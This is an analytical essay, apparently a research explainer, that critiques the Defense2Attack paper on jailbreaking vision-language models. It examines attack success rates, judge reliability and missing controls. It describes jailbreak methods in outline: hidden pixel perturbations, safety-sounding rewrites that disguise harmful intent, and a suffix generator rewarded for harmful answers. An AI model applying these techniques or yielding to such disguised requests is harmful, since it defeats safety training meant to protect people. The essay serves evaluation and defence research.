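# Do weak defences make stronger jailbreaks easier to find in vision-language models?

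## What is the claim, and what must one know to judge it?

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text and answer in text, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer anyway. *Defense-to-Attack* (Zhao, Zheng and Ma, 2025) claims that a jailbreak against a VLM works more often, and in fewer tries, when the attacker builds a weak defence into the jailbreak itself.

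This finding is odd, because developers normally add safety wording to a prompt, such as a reminder that the request may be unethical or risky, in the hope of getting more refusals. An attacker who adds such a reminder to his own request would seem to be making it less likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues' experiments do not show that weak defences in general help attackers. If that broader claim were true, any developer who ships an imperfect safeguard might be making matters worse, and all safeguards so far are imperfect. Seeing why the experiments don't support it takes some knowledge of how these models work and how researchers count successful attacks.

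### How a VLM works, and why images matter

A typical VLM has three parts, as described in *EVA* (2026), a paper on defending models by editing them. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A projector converts those features into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted image and the typed text, and produces an answer or a refusal one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

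Images reach the language model by a different route from text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier VLMs and found that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent in images. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues), which compares attacks and defences for VLMs, traces the risk to two sources, the language model's existing weaknesses and the extra channels through which a VLM takes in information.

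Images also suit attackers because pixel values vary continuously. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the probability of a given answer. Text can only be changed in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gradient methods, which follow the slope of a function towards a better value, apply directly to images. Attackers can also use pictures of written words, and *Attack as Defense* (Li, Wang and Fang) describes both approaches as effective ways past a language model's defences.

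### What counts as a jailbreak, and as a defence

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the term "jailbreak" to smartphones in 2007, when owners of the first iPhone began to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. For AI models, NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get around restrictions on the model's output. A user who asks a harmful question in plain words and gets an answer has found a poorly defended model, but has not really jailbroken it. Researchers therefore need to report how often plain requests succeed before they attribute harmful answers to an attack.

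Defences differ in where they sit. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a study of defences for text models, distinguish six stages between the training of a model and the delivery of its answer. Four broad kinds are enough to follow the argument about VLMs:

- Safety training changes the model itself, through examples and feedback that reward refusal of harmful requests.
- A safety prompt is text that the developer places around the user's request, telling the model to treat it with care. Simple prompts of this sort can help a good deal against harmful images, according to the account of one image benchmark in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025).
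- Input cleaning alters the request before the model receives it, for example by paraphrasing it. NIST warns that this can be expensive and can degrade the model's performance.
- A filter is a separate check, often another model, that blocks a harmful request or a harmful answer. Filters have weaknesses of their own and may fail on the same inputs as the model they watch.

A weak defence lowers the success rate of known attacks but still fails against many of them, or against attackers who adapt to it. In March 2025, NIST judged that models remained highly vulnerable to attacks by their own users despite the growing number of proposed defences, so most defences of that period were presumably weak in this sense.

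The safety prompt comes closest to what Zhao and colleagues studied, but there is a large difference in who writes the text. The developer writes the safety prompt in a deployed product, while the attacker in their experiment writes the safety-sounding text as part of the attack and can choose whatever wording works best. A neutral name for such text is a "defence cue", since it need not defend anything when an attacker writes it.

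### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal weights, as does anyone who downloads an open model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An attack developed on an open model may still work on a closed one, which researchers call transfer, so keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it.

Under NIST's stricter definition, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and an attacker with partial knowledge is "gray-box". Zhao and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but that attacker has only the weights, and can't see the developer's standing instructions, the training data or any safeguards that run alongside the model. We can therefore learn little from their set-up about how much knowing a defence helps an attacker, or about adaptive attacks, which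 an attacker designs or tunes against the particular defence in place.

### How researchers count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge is usually another model, but may be a person. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is about two things that can go wrong with this number even when everyone is honest.

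The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many attempts are allowed per request. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, for every request. With one attempt per request, the ASR is 20%. If we allow five attempts and count a request as a success when any of them works, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the ASR rises to 67% with the same attack and model. In general, a chance p per attempt gives a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of success within N attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% within 392 attempts. They take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per request and its rival had one.

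The formula assumes that every request has the same chance, which real requests do not. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR is also 20% on one attempt, and it is still 20% after five. Luo and Han supply a real case. They put 100 harmful requests to several text models in plain words, without any jailbreak, and allowed different numbers of attempts. The entries are the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once:

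| Attempts allowed | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 15 | 83 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 36 | 94 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 98 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 7% of requests within five attempts and 11% within 80. If every request had the same chance of success, the second figure would have been about 69%, so most requests had almost no chance and a few succeeded easily. Almost every request succeeded against Vicuna, an older open model, given enough attempts. All three open VLMs that Zhao and colleagues attacked, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, use a version of Vicuna as their language model and were therefore weakly defended.

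So an ASR means little without the number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison puts their own method at a disadvantage, giving it one attempt per request while BAP, an earlier attack that also combines image and text, gets up to five. But the count leaves out the optimisation that comes before an attempt, so a single attempt can still take a lot of effort.

The other weak point is the judge. A judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some harmful answers and it flags some harmless ones. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate one should expect to observe is then

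TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, each system actually produces harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On one system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives an observed rate of 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives an observed rate of 60%.

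The same thing can happen between two attacks on a single system. An attack that talks a lot about safety may well draw answers that do too, and a judge might mislabel those answers more often, in either direction. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, as their judge, and they report no comparison of its labels with human ones. Their figures may still be right, but small differences between attacks are hard to interpret without that comparison.

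### The four test sets

Zhao and colleagues drew their harmful requests from four collections of very different sizes.

Harmful Instructions has 40 requests, so each one moves the ASR by 2.5 percentage points, and chance alone can shift a rate near 50% by about 15 points either way (a 95% margin). The study also uses a random sample of 100 requests from AdvBench, an early and popular list for text models. The margin for that sample is about 10 points. Luo and Han note that AdvBench contains duplicates, so the sample may have somewhat fewer than 100 different requests.

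MM-SafetyBench is the only one of the four designed around images from the start. It has 1,680 questions, each paired with three types of image according to *SGM* (2025), for 5,040 pairs in all. With that many questions, the margin for chance is a little over 2 points. Of the 13 scenarios in *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), two concern politics, where a model fails if it expresses an opinion of its own, and three concern legal, financial and health matters. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which presents a defence for VLMs, uses only eight of the scenarios because even text-only models did poorly on the others. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), an October 2026 benchmark that still reuses MM-SafetyBench questions, likewise keeps eight categories and drops the political, legal, financial and health ones. An ASR over all 13 scenarios therefore combines dangerous help, such as writing malware, with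 opinions and advice that few people would consider as serious.

*JailBreakV* (2024) introduced the largest set, RedTeam-2K, which has 2,000 requests under 16 safety policies. The requests come from eight sources, including AdvBench, according to the dataset notes in *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). Agreement between results on RedTeam-2K and AdvBench is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

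### Four claims that sound alike

"Weak defences help attackers" can mean at least four different things. Each needs its own comparison, and a positive result for one does not show that the others are true.

1. *Defence-like wording inside the attacker's input helps the attack.* To test this, run the same attack twice, once with safety-sounding language and once with neutral language of similar length and polish. The model, the requests, the judge and the number of attempts must all stay the same. Leaving out the rewriting altogether is a poorer control, because rewriting changes much else about a request besides its safety talk. The target's own defences play no part in this test.

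2. *A deployed weak defence backfires*, meaning that the ASR rises above the undefended level once the developer adds it. Here the comparison is between one model with the defence and the same model without it, under the same attacks and the same number of attempts. Luo and Han use such a design. For each attack they take the drop in ASR as a share of the original rate: a fall from 40% to 30% scores 25%, and a rise from 40% to 50% would score −25%. They then average over attacks. A good average can hide a backfire against one particular attack, so anyone looking for backfires has to read the results attack by attack.

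3. *An attack on a weaker version is a stepping stone to a stronger one.* The test needs two attackers with equal total effort, both aiming at the stronger version. One begins with an attack that already works on the weaker version, the other begins from nothing, and the effort spent on the weaker version counts towards the total. Transfer alone cannot settle the matter. An attack may carry over from weak to strong while a fresh attack on the strong version would have been just as quick.

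4. *A defence's behaviour gives the attacker information.* A refusal, a block by a filter or a visible confidence score may each show an attacker how close an attempt came. The way to find out is to keep the defence fixed and vary what the attacker can observe of it. NIST lists limits on the number of queries and on the detail of a model's output among the measures that may make attacks harder. Those measures make most sense if probing teaches attackers something, but a list of measures is not a measurement of how much.

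One of these claims can easily be true while the other is false. For example, a filter's error messages might leak information that helps attackers improve their inputs, even though the filter cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 20%. The developer should keep this filter despite the leak.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment bears only on the claim about wording in the attacker's input. They compare different attacks on targets with fixed defences. They never add or remove a safety prompt or filter, or attack a weaker and a stronger version of the same model. They do transfer their attack to Gemini, a commercial Google model with stronger safety training, but that changes the whole model and not just its defences. Their title refers to bypassing weak defences, which sounds like a claim about targets. The abstract of the journal version, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-to-attack*,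 replaces the earlier abstract's "weak defense" with "weak defense cues", which more accurately describes what went into the attack.

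## Where did the claim come from?

The idea grew out of work on defence. In October 2024, eleven months before the attack preprint, *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to protect VLMs against jailbreaks. All three people who wrote the attack preprint had worked on that defence, as had Yige Li, who joined them for the journal version.

The attack, called Defense2Attack, has the same three parts as BlueSuffix but uses each for the opposite purpose. The main text of the preprint doesn't mention BlueSuffix, but it is fairly safe to infer that the attack was derived from it, because the two papers share their structure, much of their notation and some whole sentences.

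### BlueSuffix, the defence

BlueSuffix sits between the user and the model. It is designed for defenders who have no access to the model's weights, so a company could put it in front of somebody else's commercial model. It alters the image and the text so that the model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, rather than trying to detect and block such requests itself.

The first part is an image purifier. It adds random noise to the picture in small steps, which masks any fine pixel changes an attacker has made. A diffusion model, which has learned to recover images from noise, then removes the noise. The cleaned picture looks almost unchanged to a person.

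A text purifier, which is a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments), checks the written request for hidden risks. If it finds none, it passes the request on unchanged. Otherwise, it rewrites the request in a way that should make the risk easier to notice, but keeps the original meaning.

Finally, a small language model writes a suffix, a short reminder that goes at the end of the text. Zhao and colleagues trained this generator by trial and error. The generator wrote a suffix, the VLM answered, and a judge gave a reward R of 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The generator learned to maximise the average of

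R − β × D,

where D measures how far it has drifted from the ordinary language model it started as, and β sets how much the drift counts. Without the penalty, a generator can collapse into repeating whatever phrase happened to earn a reward early on.

The defence worked well in its authors' tests. Against BAP, the earlier attack on image and text together, they measured the following ASRs on LLaVA-1.5, averaged over the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench:

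| Defence in place | ASR of BAP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.02 |
| Image purifier only | 32.47 |
| Ordinary safety prompt | 28.36 |
| Image purifier and safety prompt | 11.84 |
| BlueSuffix | 4.65 |

On MiniGPT-4, BlueSuffix cut the rate from 62.26% to 9.37%. Its effect on ordinary users seems modest. LLaVA properly answered 81.6% of 500 harmless requests with no defence, 78.0% with BlueSuffix, and 74.8% with the ordinary safety prompt instead.

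### The rewrites that went wrong

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the text purifier, used alone, sometimes turned a jailbreak prompt into a stronger one. In an appendix, they give an example of a prompt that GPT-4o had rewritten this way.

This could happen because the purifier has to preserve the meaning of what it rewrites, and it works partly by adding detail. A harmful request therefore survives the rewrite, perhaps in a clearer and fuller form, along with a hint that something may be wrong. The defence then depends on whether the VLM acts on the hint, because a VLM that ignores it has only been given a better-written harmful request.

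The results by topic include a small case of this kind. On questions about financial advice, BAP succeeded 4.19% of the time against an undefended MiniGPT-4 and 7.19% of the time against MiniGPT-4 with the full BlueSuffix defence. The percentages imply a rise from 7 questions to 12, out of 167. The authors explain that the model can detect the original jailbreak text, but often responds to the rewritten text with a harmful answer plus a disclaimer. They add that the suffix reduces the problem to some extent. Financial advice was the only topic on which they had trained the suffix generator, though they used LLaVA's answers for this, not MiniGPT-4's. On LLaVA, the rate for this topic fell from 4.19% to 2.40%.

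Five extra questions are weak evidence, and the purifier usually helped. According to its designers, it rewrote most jailbreak prompts in a way that let the model detect the harm, and on its own it did better than the ordinary safety prompt. They had found an occasional side effect. But even if most rewrites help the defence, an attacker can look for the kind of safety-sounding rewrite that fails and produce it on purpose.

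### The attack, part by part

Defense2Attack does this. Here are the two designs next to each other:

| | BlueSuffix | Defense2Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Removes an attacker's hidden pixel changes | Adds hidden pixel changes that encourage the model to answer |
| Text | Rewrites the request so that its risks stand out | Rewrites the request in safety-sounding language that disguises its purpose |
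| Suffix | Adds a short ending, with a reward for harmless answers | Adds a short ending, with a reward for harmful answers |
| Access to the model | Black-box | White-box, for the image part |
| Topics used to train the suffix generator | One of the 13 in MM-SafetyBench | All 13 |
| Stated aim | Make a harmful answer as unlikely as possible | Make a harmful answer as likely as possible |

The stated aims differ only by a change of sign. Write x for the image and text that go in, y* for a harmful answer, and p(y* | x) for the probability that the model gives that answer to that input. The defender looks for a way D of altering the input that achieves

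min log p(y* | D(x)),

and the attacker looks for an alteration A that achieves

max log p(y* | A(x)).

The logarithm is there for convenience. A model produces its answer token by token, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of many small numbers. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, and whatever raises the log also raises the probability.

No part of either system directly minimises or maximises this quantity, so these formulas make both sound more mathematical than they are. In the attack, the image part raises the probability of some encouraging sentences, not of the harmful answer itself. The suffix generator optimises for the judge's verdict. The safety-sounding text, which the whole claim is about, comes from a language model following written instructions. Zhao and colleagues say they expect the rewritten text to maximise the probability of a harmful answer, but nothing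 in the rewriting step calculates that probability, so only experiments can show whether the wording helps.

Zhao and colleagues advertise the attack as needing no "computationally intensive optimization". This is fair for each new request, since the attacker can reuse the altered image and the trained generator, but somebody has to compute the image and train the generator first.

### Results on the three open models

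Zhao and colleagues tested Defense2Attack on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The table gives the ASR in per cent for a plain request with an unaltered image, for whichever earlier attack did best in their comparison, and for Defense2Attack. On MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam-2K, the best earlier attack was always BAP.

| Test set | Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
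| MM-SafetyBench | Plain request | 20.71 | 12.02 | 12.08 |
| | Best earlier attack | 61.02 | 62.26 | 58.48 |
| | Defense2Attack | 82.08 | 79.94 | 77.20 |
| AdvBench (100 requests) | Plain request | 29 | 23 | 24 |
| | Best earlier attack | 80 | 66 | 60 |
| | Defense2Attack | 81 | 74 | 73 |
| Harmful Instructions (40 requests) | Plain request | 32.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| | Best earlier attack | 57.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
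| | Defense2Attack | 77.5 | 70 | 65 |
| RedTeam-2K | Plain request | 33.80 | 29.15 | 30.05 |
| | Best earlier attack | 80.20 | 82.20 | 77.05 |
| | Defense2Attack | 82.60 | 82.35 | 78.87 |

Defense2Attack comes first in all twelve comparisons, with one attempt per request against up to five for BAP. As a demonstration that the attack works on these models, this is convincing. They were weakly protected to begin with, but plain requests mostly failed and the attack mostly succeeded. (The attack also did far better than plain requests against Gemini, at lower rates.)

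The attack's lead over earlier attacks varies greatly with the test set. On MM-SafetyBench it beats BAP by 21, 18 and 19 percentage points. On RedTeam-2K the lead is 2.4, 0.15 and 1.8 points, and 0.15 points is three requests out of 2,000. On AdvBench it beats the best earlier attack on LLaVA by one request. One possible reason is that the suffix generator was trained on all the topics in MM-SafetyBench, while the RedTeam-2K requests were new to it. Matching BAP with a fifth of the attempts is still a gain in efficiency, but then the headline should be about efficiency. The evidence for "stronger" comes largely from MM-SafetyBench and the two small sets.

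BAP's MM-SafetyBench scores for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 match the undefended scores in the BlueSuffix paper to the second decimal, so the team probably reused its earlier measurements. This is fine if the judge and its instructions stayed the same, and it lets us look up how BAP did on each topic.

On LLaVA, BAP averaged about 87% over eight topics, which include fraud, physical harm and violations of privacy. It averaged 19% over the other five, which cover political lobbying, government decisions and legal, financial and health advice. Even if Defense2Attack had succeeded on every question in the first eight topics, it would have needed to succeed on more than half of the questions in the other five to reach 82% overall. So at least three-fifths of its lead over BAP on LLaVA must come from those five topics.

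These are the same five topics that some other studies of VLM safety leave out. An attack scores higher on this benchmark if it gets a model to give an opinion on a tax question where BAP got a refusal or a vague answer, but that doesn't obviously make the attack more dangerous. BAP had left little room for improvement on the topics that most people would worry about, and Zhao and colleagues give no breakdown by topic that would show whether their attack did better on those.

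The judge is another reason for caution, because in both projects GPT-4o supplied the rewards for training the suffix generator and also scored the final results. A generator trained this way may learn to exploit GPT-4o's scoring as well as to influence the VLM, which would make both the defence and the attack look more effective than they are. BlueSuffix was partially checked with a separate toxicity scorer, which rates text from 0 to 1. LLaVA's answers averaged 0.20 under BAP and 0.03 with the defence, about the same as a friendly greeting. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the check, consider this scorer too lenient to judge jailbreaks, but the drop is at least consistent with the defence working. The preprint on the attack has no second measure of this kind.

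### Why would safety wording help an attacker?

Some defences add safety cues to a request to make the model more cautious. Zhao and colleagues observed that cues of a particular design can have the opposite effect. A request rewritten with these cues appears to warn the model that the input may be malicious, but this creates "a deceptive context of safety", in which the model fails to detect the real intent and complies.

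One can make this argument stronger than they do. A VLM has no independent information about who is asking or why, so it has to infer the purpose of a request largely from its wording. People who write at length about risk and responsibility are usually responsible people, such as teachers, moderators and safety researchers, and a model trained on human text will have learned this association. Refusing everyone who mentions danger would make the model useless to them. So safety language is reasonable evidence of good intent as long as bad actors don't imitate it, but imitating it is easy. The model receives all its text as one stream, and may not reliably distinguish a developer's warning from an attacker's.

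On this account, the same sentence could make a model more likely to treat a request as harmful when the developer adds it to every request, and less likely when an attacker works it into one. That would reconcile one research group's 2024 finding that safety wording helps defence with its 2025 finding that it helps attacks.

The BlueSuffix experiments suggest a different explanation, though. There the model often gave a harmful answer with a disclaimer, so it had presumably recognised the risk. The text gave it a way to be cautious and helpful at once, by acknowledging the risk and then answering. Developers need models that are better at recognising harmful requests if the wording hides the intent, but better recognition won't help if the model recognises the request and answers anyway. In that case, training should stop treating a disclaimer as a substitute for a refusal.

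Researchers could tell these apart by, for instance, asking the model to classify the rewritten request before answering it, or counting disclaimers in the harmful answers. The preprint reports neither test, so its explanation remains a plausible hypothesis. Even the cause of the result is unsettled, because the attack also changes the image, adds a suffix and rewrites the request in other ways.

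### Whose weak defence?

The "weak defence" in this attack is the attacker's own wording, and the researchers never varied the strength of a target's defences.

The Defense2Attack preprint includes no test against BlueSuffix or any other added defence. This is a pity, because the researchers had nearly everything they needed. The BlueSuffix paper already reports BAP's success rate against LLaVA at increasing levels of protection, from no defence, through a safety prompt and image cleaning, to the full system. Running Defense2Attack against the same defences would have shown whether safety-sounding attacks do unusually well against models that rely on safety-sounding prompts, which is the version of the claim that ought to worry developers. It would also have shown whether BlueSuffix can stop an attack built on its own approach.

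The abstract of the journal version, in the November 2026 volume of *Pattern Recognition*, uses the more careful phrase "weak defense cues". But Zhao and colleagues list the same three components there, with the same number of models and benchmarks as before, and mention no experiment on deployed defences.

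## Did the defensive wording cause the stronger attack?

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation on MM-SafetyBench, testing the parts of their attack separately and in combination to find out which part made it effective. The results are good evidence that rewriting a request makes a jailbreak much more likely to succeed. But the paper's headline claim depends on the defensive wording in the rewrite being the reason, and the ablation provides almost no evidence for that.

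### What each part adds

Plain requests with an unaltered image succeeded 21% of the time against LLaVA-1.5 and 12% of the time against MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. GPT-4o's rewritten requests, without the altered image or the suffix, succeeded over 60% of the time on the open models and over 40% on Gemini. The rewriting added at least 39 points on LLaVA-1.5 and about 48 on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. With 1,680 questions, those gaps are too large to be due to chance.

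The altered image alone also did better than plain requests. The suffix alone did not do well, which is unsurprising because Zhao and colleagues trained the suffix generator on requests they had already rewritten. Text plus suffix beat text plus image, so they conclude that the suffix contributes more than the image. This follows for MM-SafetyBench, but they ran the ablation only on that benchmark, which also supplied the generator's training topics. The suffix may well add less on unfamiliar requests.

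The full attack reached 77% to 82% on the open models, so the suffix and image together add at most about 20 points to the text. BAP, the strongest earlier attack, scored 58% to 62% on the same questions. If "over 60%" for the text alone means the low sixties, the defensive text only matches BAP, and the lead comes from the suffix and image, which were not designed to look like a defence. Zhao and colleagues present the ablation as a chart and state few exact rates, so the text may contribute more than this. But the claim that defensive wording makes jailbreaks "stronger" than earlier ones holds only if the wording accounts for the lead, which is doubtful even on their own figures.

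### The missing control

When GPT-4o rewrites a request, it adds safety-sounding language, but it also reasons about how to disguise the purpose, and it probably writes more fluently and at greater length than whoever wrote the original question. Any of these could explain the higher success rate.

It helps to split the effect in two. Call a rewrite "neutral" if the same model produces it, with the same effort at disguise and the same level of detail, but without any safety talk. Then

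ASR(defensive) − ASR(plain) = [ASR(neutral) − ASR(plain)] + [ASR(defensive) − ASR(neutral)].

Zhao and colleagues measured the left-hand side, which is at least 39 points. The first bracket is the effect of rewriting in general, and the second is the effect of defensive wording. They never tested a neutral rewrite, so their results can't separate the two effects. The second bracket could be 30 points or zero. It could even be negative, which would mean the defensive wording made the attack weaker.

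Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already made this kind of comparison in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, the paper that introduced BAP. They compared four ways of producing the attack text, including simple rephrasing by a language model, and their own method did best. Zhao and colleagues could have tested their method in a similar way.

One neutral rewrite would not have been enough, though, because small choices in the rewriter's instructions can change an attack's success rate a lot. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) studied PAIR, an attack on text models in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it. PAIR comes with three sets of instructions for the rewriter, none of them built around defensive wording. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the three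 sets had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69% after three rounds of rewriting. Against the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the rates were 61%, 64% and 75%. The rewriter, the requests and the judge were the same throughout.

So changing the instructions can move the ASR by 14 to 16 points without any defence cue. (After a single round, the gap was 7 points on both models.) If Zhao and colleagues had tried one neutral set of instructions and found that their defensive set scored 10 points higher, this would not have shown that the defensive wording caused the difference, because sets without a defence cue can differ by that much too.

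### Can BAP stand in for the control?

BAP is the closest thing to a neutral rewrite in the experiments, because it also uses a language model to rewrite the request but has no particular defensive theme. Its success rate on MM-SafetyBench was about 60%, compared with 12% to 21% for plain requests, so an attack can evidently achieve most of the stronger attack's success rate without defensive wording.

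This is suggestive, but BAP differs from a proper control in several ways. It uses an altered image that encourages the model to answer, allows up to five attempts, and has a rewriter that analyses each failed answer before the next attempt. Without these advantages, BAP would score lower, and the defensive wording could account for more of the newer attack's success. But Ying and colleagues used ChatGPT as the rewriter, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is the better writer, some of the newer attack's success is unrelated to safety language.

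It is also unclear how much the extra attempts help. Ying and colleagues found that BAP gained most from the first rewrite and levelled off after about five, so BAP with a single rewrite might keep much of its success. The rounds mattered more for PAIR. With its best instructions, its success rate against Mistral-7B rose from 24% after one round to 47% after two and 69% after three. BAP checks for success after every attempt, so its success rate after one attempt should have been easy to report.

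The best evidence that the defensive wording helped is that the newer attack still beats BAP without the suffix, and with fewer attempts. Both attacks then use an altered image and a rewritten request, so the newer attack's way of rewriting seems better than BAP's. But the attacks also differ in their writer, instructions and images, so we still can't tell whether the defensive wording made the difference.

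There is also a problem with the scores themselves. Ying and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 on the same 13 topics, with some AdvBench requests added, and their results look very different underneath:

| Topics | Plain request (%) | BAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight topics such as fraud, malware and physical harm | 5 | 53 |
| Five topics: politics, government, legal, financial and health | 89 | 92 |
| All 13 | 37 | 68 |

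Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 12% for plain requests to MiniGPT-4 and 62% for BAP. Their BAP average is close to Ying and colleagues', but their rate for plain requests is much lower. Even if all the successes behind the 12% were in the five topics of the second row, the rate on those topics would be under a third, whereas Ying and colleagues found 89%.

A plain request contains no attack, so the two groups most likely counted different things as harmful. Ying and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the answers and three volunteers check them, and they seem to have counted almost any substantive answer about money or politics as harmful. Money and politics account for five of the benchmark's 13 topics, so any lead measured over all 13 depends partly on what the judge counts as harmful in those five.

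Language models that act as judges are sensitive to their instructions in other settings too. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on translation, code and knowledge questions, and tried to trick them into giving bad answers high marks. A judge's resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Of the models compared, GPT-4o inflated its scores least on average, which is mildly reassuring, but the study did not test it on labelling jailbreaks.

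### Safety talk can also do the opposite

The same team's earlier defence, BlueSuffix, supplies a comparison that they did not draw. Zhao and colleagues ran it on plain harmful requests from RedTeam-2K, not just on jailbreaks. BlueSuffix also has GPT-4o rewrite the request so that the text mentions possible risks, and also adds a suffix. Here are both systems on the same requests and models, with the ASR in per cent:

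| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.80 | 29.15 | 30.05 |
| Plain request after BlueSuffix | 8.00 | 16.95 | 10.10 |
| Defense2Attack | 82.60 | 82.35 | 78.87 |

Both systems start from the same harmful questions and add talk of safety, but one cuts the attack success rate by two-fifths to three-quarters, while the other more than doubles it. Safety talk alone therefore can't explain why the attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the cues need a "specific design" to work.

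This comparison isn't clean either, because the two suffix generators were trained for opposite purposes and the images were treated differently. Still, if safety wording helps or hurts depending on its design, then "weak defence" only names a style, and what needs explaining is the effect of the design. An attacker who can choose the design and keep what succeeds could perhaps make other styles work as well, but nobody has compared them.

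### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

Defense2Attack's lead over BAP almost disappears on RedTeam-2K, whose requests the suffix generator had not seen before. Its larger lead elsewhere may be due to the generator having learned those test requests.

Its training data came from MM-SafetyBench, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a split between training and test questions, so some or all of the test questions may have been in the training data. They also ran a test on RedTeam-2K, which they present as a test on unseen requests.

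The table shows the newer attack's lead over BAP on both sets. RedTeam-2K is easier for every method, which leaves less room for a lead, so the table also gives the share of BAP's failures that the newer attack eliminates.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on MM-SafetyBench (points) | 21.06 | 17.68 | 18.72 |
| Lead on RedTeam-2K (points) | 2.40 | 0.15 | 1.82 |
| BAP's failures eliminated, MM-SafetyBench | 54% | 47% | 45% |
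| BAP's failures eliminated, RedTeam-2K | 12% | 1% | 8% |

The lead shrinks even after this allowance. With 2,000 requests, chance can shift the difference between two attacks by about 2.5 points either way, so the attacks are roughly tied on RedTeam-2K.

However, Defense2Attack did not do worse on the unfamiliar requests. On LLaVA it scored 82.60% with them and 82.08% with the familiar topics, and it also did slightly better with them on the other two models. BAP improved by 19 or 20 points and caught up. If the generator had merely memorised MM-SafetyBench, we would expect Defense2Attack's score to drop. Possibly the easier questions hid a drop. Or perhaps about a fifth of the requests in either set can't get past the judge with any attack of this type, and both attacks have reached that limit.

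The ablation suggests that memorisation doesn't explain all of the lead over BAP, because the image and text still beat BAP on MM-SafetyBench without the trained suffix. Training on the test topics may explain some of the lead, and the judging of the five disputed topics may explain some more, but checking this would require a breakdown by topic.

### How much can 100 requests tell us?

On AdvBench, Defense2Attack succeeded against LLaVA on 81 requests out of 100. AutoDAN, an earlier attack that changes only the text, succeeded on 80. To see how much such figures could vary by luck, one can use the Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus" margin when samples are small or rates are near 0 or 100%. For an observed rate p in n trials, its ends are

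[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Put in p = 0.81 and n = 100. The term z²/2n is 0.019, the square root comes to 0.040, and the denominator is 1.038. The interval runs from 72.2% to 87.5%. For AutoDAN's 80 out of 100, it runs from 71.1% to 86.7%.

The two intervals are nearly identical, so the result doesn't show which attack is better on LLaVA. On AdvBench, the leads over the best earlier attack on each of the other models are 8 points for MiniGPT-4 and 13 for InstructBLIP. At this sample size, a lead must be about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the InstructBLIP lead is borderline and the MiniGPT-4 lead is too small to rule out chance.

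The uncertainty is greater for Harmful Instructions, which has only 40 requests. On LLaVA, Defense2Attack succeeded on 31 of them, and the interval for its success rate is 62% to 88%. VAA, an attack that changes only the image, succeeded on 23, with an interval of 42% to 71%. With so few requests, the 20-point gap is right at the edge of what chance could produce.

These intervals assume that each attack was tested on its own random sample of requests. If both were tested on the same requests, comparing the results request by request would be more sensitive, but Zhao and colleagues publish only the totals.

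### One attempt, after a lot of practice

Counting one attempt for Defense2Attack against up to five for BAP leaves out the preparation, which is considerable.

The altered image takes 5,000 optimisation steps, against 3,000 for BAP. The difference is modest because an attacker can reuse the same image for every request. The suffix generator takes more work to train. Zhao and colleagues trained it for about 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. In each pass, the target model gives a new answer to every training request, and each answer is effectively another jailbreak attempt.

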